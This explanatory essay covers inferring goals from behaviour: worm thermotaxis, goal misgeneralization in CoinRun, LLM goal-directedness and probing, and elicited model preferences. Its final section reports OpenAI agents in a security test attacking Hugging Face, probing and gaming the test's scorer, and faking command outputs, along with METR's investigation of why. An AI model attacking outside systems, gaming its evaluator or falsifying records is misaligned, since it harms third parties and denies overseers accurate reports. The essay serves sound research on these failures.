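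If the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has lived at 20°C with plenty of food, it heads for 20°C when placed on a plate that is warmer at one end, but if it has gone hungry at 20°C, it avoids that temperature. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) tracked groups of 80 to 150 worms for an hour at a time, on plates that ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C.

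A worm cannot see where it is on the plate, so they took its state $s$ to be the temperature and how fast the temperature is changing. Their model separates momentum from preference. Let $P(s'\mid s)$ be the probability that the worm would get from $s$ to $s'$ by carrying on as before, with some random wobble, and let $v(s')$ be the value of getting there. Then

$$\pi(s'\mid s)\propto P(s'\mid s)\,e^{v(s')}.$$

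For example, suppose momentum alone would make a worm equally likely to move somewhere warmer or cooler, and it values the warmer place 1 unit more. It will go to the warmer place 73% of the time. If momentum alone would have taken it there 80% of the time, it will go there 92% of the time. An observer who ignored momentum would overestimate how much the worm values the warmer place.

For well-fed worms, the inferred value was highest at a steady 20°C. At other temperatures, they preferred to be getting closer to 20°C. They also had some preference for a steady temperature wherever they were, which fits their known habit of crawling along lines of equal temperature. Starved worms kept this preference for a steady temperature, but they valued 20°C less than the temperatures around it, and the inferred values no longer depended on whether they were heading toward 20°C.

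Yamaguchi and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. A model based on temperature alone was significantly worse at predicting the fed worms' movements in held-out data. To check whether aimless wandering could produce the same preferences, they made 1,000 scrambled temperature records as smooth as the real ones. Both preferences were stronger in the real data than chance would explain ($p<0.001$ for each). Simulated worms that followed the inferred values also gathered around 20°C. However, the worms' occasional sharp turns bore no clear relation to the inferred values, so the method does not explain them.

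The study fitted a new set of values to the starved worms and did not test whether values inferred from one group predict the behaviour of another. The values inferred from the fed worms would have predicted that the starved worms move in the wrong direction. Perhaps all the worms want food, but the fed ones have learned to expect it at 20°C and the starved ones have learned to expect none there. If so, the two groups have the same goal but different beliefs, and $v$ combines the goal and the belief in one number. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that the fed worms head for 20°C because they have learned to associate it with food.

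A similar problem arises with the worms whose AFD neurons Yamaguchi and colleagues had destroyed. These neurons sense how the temperature is changing. Without them, worms moved toward the cold, and the inferred value rose steadily as the temperature fell. The researchers suggest that these worms could no longer tell whether warming or cooling was an improvement. That seems more likely than the literal reading, that losing a sensor made them prefer cold, but it doesn't explain why they ended up in the cold.

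### Aiming short and changing one's mind

Limits on skill can look like preferences in people too. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) infers what people are trying to minimise from their movements in three experiments. Its model assumes that people allow for errors in their own perception and movement. Suppose someone slides a puck toward a line 100 centimetres away. Her typical error is about 30% of the distance she aims for (a lognormal error with $\sigma=0.3$), and she wants to minimise her average squared miss. Her best aim is $100\,e^{-1.5\times0.3^2}\approx87$ centimetres, because aiming further also makes her errors larger. An observer who ignored these errors would conclude that she wanted the puck to stop short of the line.

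The worm study also assumed that an animal's reward stays the same throughout the recording. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, drops this assumption. It represents an animal's reward as a weighted mixture of a few "goal maps", which describe how attractive each place is, and lets the weights change over time. Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to two groups of mice exploring a labyrinth and found interpretable maps for both.

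This suits an animal that drinks, explores and then goes home. But if the weights could change freely from one step to the next, the model could explain almost any path as a change in what the mouse wanted. The explanation is useful only if a few maps and fairly gradual changes in the weights are enough to predict where the mouse goes next.

### The coin at the end of the level

Even when experimenters specify an artificial agent's reward, that doesn't settle what the agent has learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) showed this with an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs from left to right past obstacles and monsters. The agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training.

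After the agent had learned to play well, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to other places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had predicted the same behaviour on every training level, so watching the agent on those levels could not have distinguished the two goals.

The agent kept its skill, so incompetence doesn't easily explain the result. But the experiment doesn't identify a single goal, because the agent's behaviour fits both "get to the end" and "keep moving right". Separating the two would require a level that ends on the left.

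### Is a language model unable, or not trying?

In most tests of a language model's goal-directedness, the experimenter states the goal in the prompt and asks how well the model pursues it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Everitt and colleagues, tries to separate effort from ability. In one task, a model has to build as tall a tower as it can from two blocks, but it can measure the blocks only with a noisy instrument. The experimenters separately test how well it estimates heights, and simulate what it would achieve if it made full use of that ability. The score is essentially

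$$\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average height of a tower made from two randomly chosen blocks.

Suppose random towers average 20 centimetres and a model with this ability could average 28. If the model actually averages 24, halfway between the two, it scores 0.5, perhaps because it measured each block once and stopped. A model that measures less accurately might also average 24, but it scores 1 if that is the best it could do.

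Everitt and colleagues find that this score differs from plain performance and is fairly consistent across tasks, and that most of the models they tested don't make full use of their abilities. Encouraging the models in the prompt made only a moderate difference. A task can be harder than its parts, so a model that measures blocks well but loses track of twenty measurements may wrongly be scored as lacking effort.

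### A map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues looked for the beliefs behind a model's mistakes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move one square at a time toward a goal on a grid. The model received the whole grid as text. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on grids of 7 by 7 squares and 78.7% on grids of 15 by 15. All of its moves were optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% were optimal in full mazes.

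Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance, but an irrelevant key did affect its behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key on 17% of trips, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. If so, we can predict the model's behaviour better by assuming that it is weakly attracted to keys as well as pursuing the goal in the prompt.

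They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was correct about 70% of the time. It usually located the goal to within two squares, but it was much worse at finding walls. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal if the probe's map had been accurate. Such a mistake looks like a sensible step toward where the model represents the goal.

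To interpret that figure, we would want to know how many of the wrong moves would be optimal on a map with random errors of the same size. There is also reason to doubt that the decoded map captures the model's beliefs. If it did, more of the model's moves should be optimal on that map than on the true one, but 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the true map. Arghal and colleagues reply that the decoded map marks a single square as the goal, whereas the model's beliefs may be spread over several. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps did better than the true map. But more moves count as optimal when there are more candidates, so this test is easier to pass.

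The model also contained traces of plans. Before it began its written reasoning, a second probe could identify its next move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The probe identified all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. After the reasoning, the next move was easier to decode (66.5%), but the map was harder to recover.

A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model used the map, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Doing this in one layer, at the places where the probes had decoded the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model processes the grid or just before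 it gives its answer. Replacing all the activity where the model processes the grid is hardly different from giving it another grid, so the experiment doesn't show that the decoded map guides the model's moves.

### Asking models what they prefer

Language models can also answer questions about their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. The choices were largely coherent, and more so in larger models. A model that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C, which would not happen if it answered at random.

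But the answers may depend on how the experimenter asks. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, swapping the two options will reverse its apparent preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, examined the related practice of using survey questions to find out which cultures' values a model shares, and found that the results varied a great deal with the format of the questions.

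Rewording a question is a kind of disturbance, like rotating the grid. If the model's preference stays the same, we can rule out that it came from one particular wording. We still don't know whether the model would act on that preference, since answers and behavior can differ. For example, the agent that moved toward a useless key might well have said, if asked, that it only wanted to reach the goal.

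### The motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

AI agents also write down reasons while they work, and investigators had to rely on these to explain the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI agents carried out while taking a computer security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to establish what goals the agents had. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

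About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, though an observer who saw only their actions might have guessed that they were looking for the test's answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that learning about the scorer was the most common reason in the transcripts. Some agents gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task or getting credentials.

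The agents' false beliefs explain much of what they did. Some of them had accidentally received impossible tasks, and within hours they had found a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it. They then spent days on further schemes. METR's understanding is that the scorer would have accepted the answers they already had, so agents that wanted to pass the test and knew this would have had little reason to continue. But these agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer, so wanting to pass explains why they kept going, much as the drone's faulty map explains why the pizza ended up on a highway.

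A single goal doesn't fit all the agents equally well, though. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Another prepared a similar experiment but cancelled it shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its own result too high. The agents that ran the experiments seem to have been working for the collective, at least at that point, while the one that cancelled put its own score first.

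The evidence also has limits. There was so much of it that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some of the records were also false, since agents had faked the output of certain commands in about 7% of the transcripts. According to Greenblatt, the faked outputs were small tests that were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to intend to deceive humans. The agents also wrote the reasoning in the transcripts, so a stated reason may not be what caused the action. The reasoning is more credible here than it might be elsewhere because it explains days of work that would otherwise look pointless.

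An experimenter could test the explanation by telling a new group of agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer in order to pass, most of them should stop pursuing the attack. If they continued, that would be evidence against the explanation. Outsiders can run such a test only if a company gives them access to the models involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR is asking for that access, and for permission to analyse the training data.
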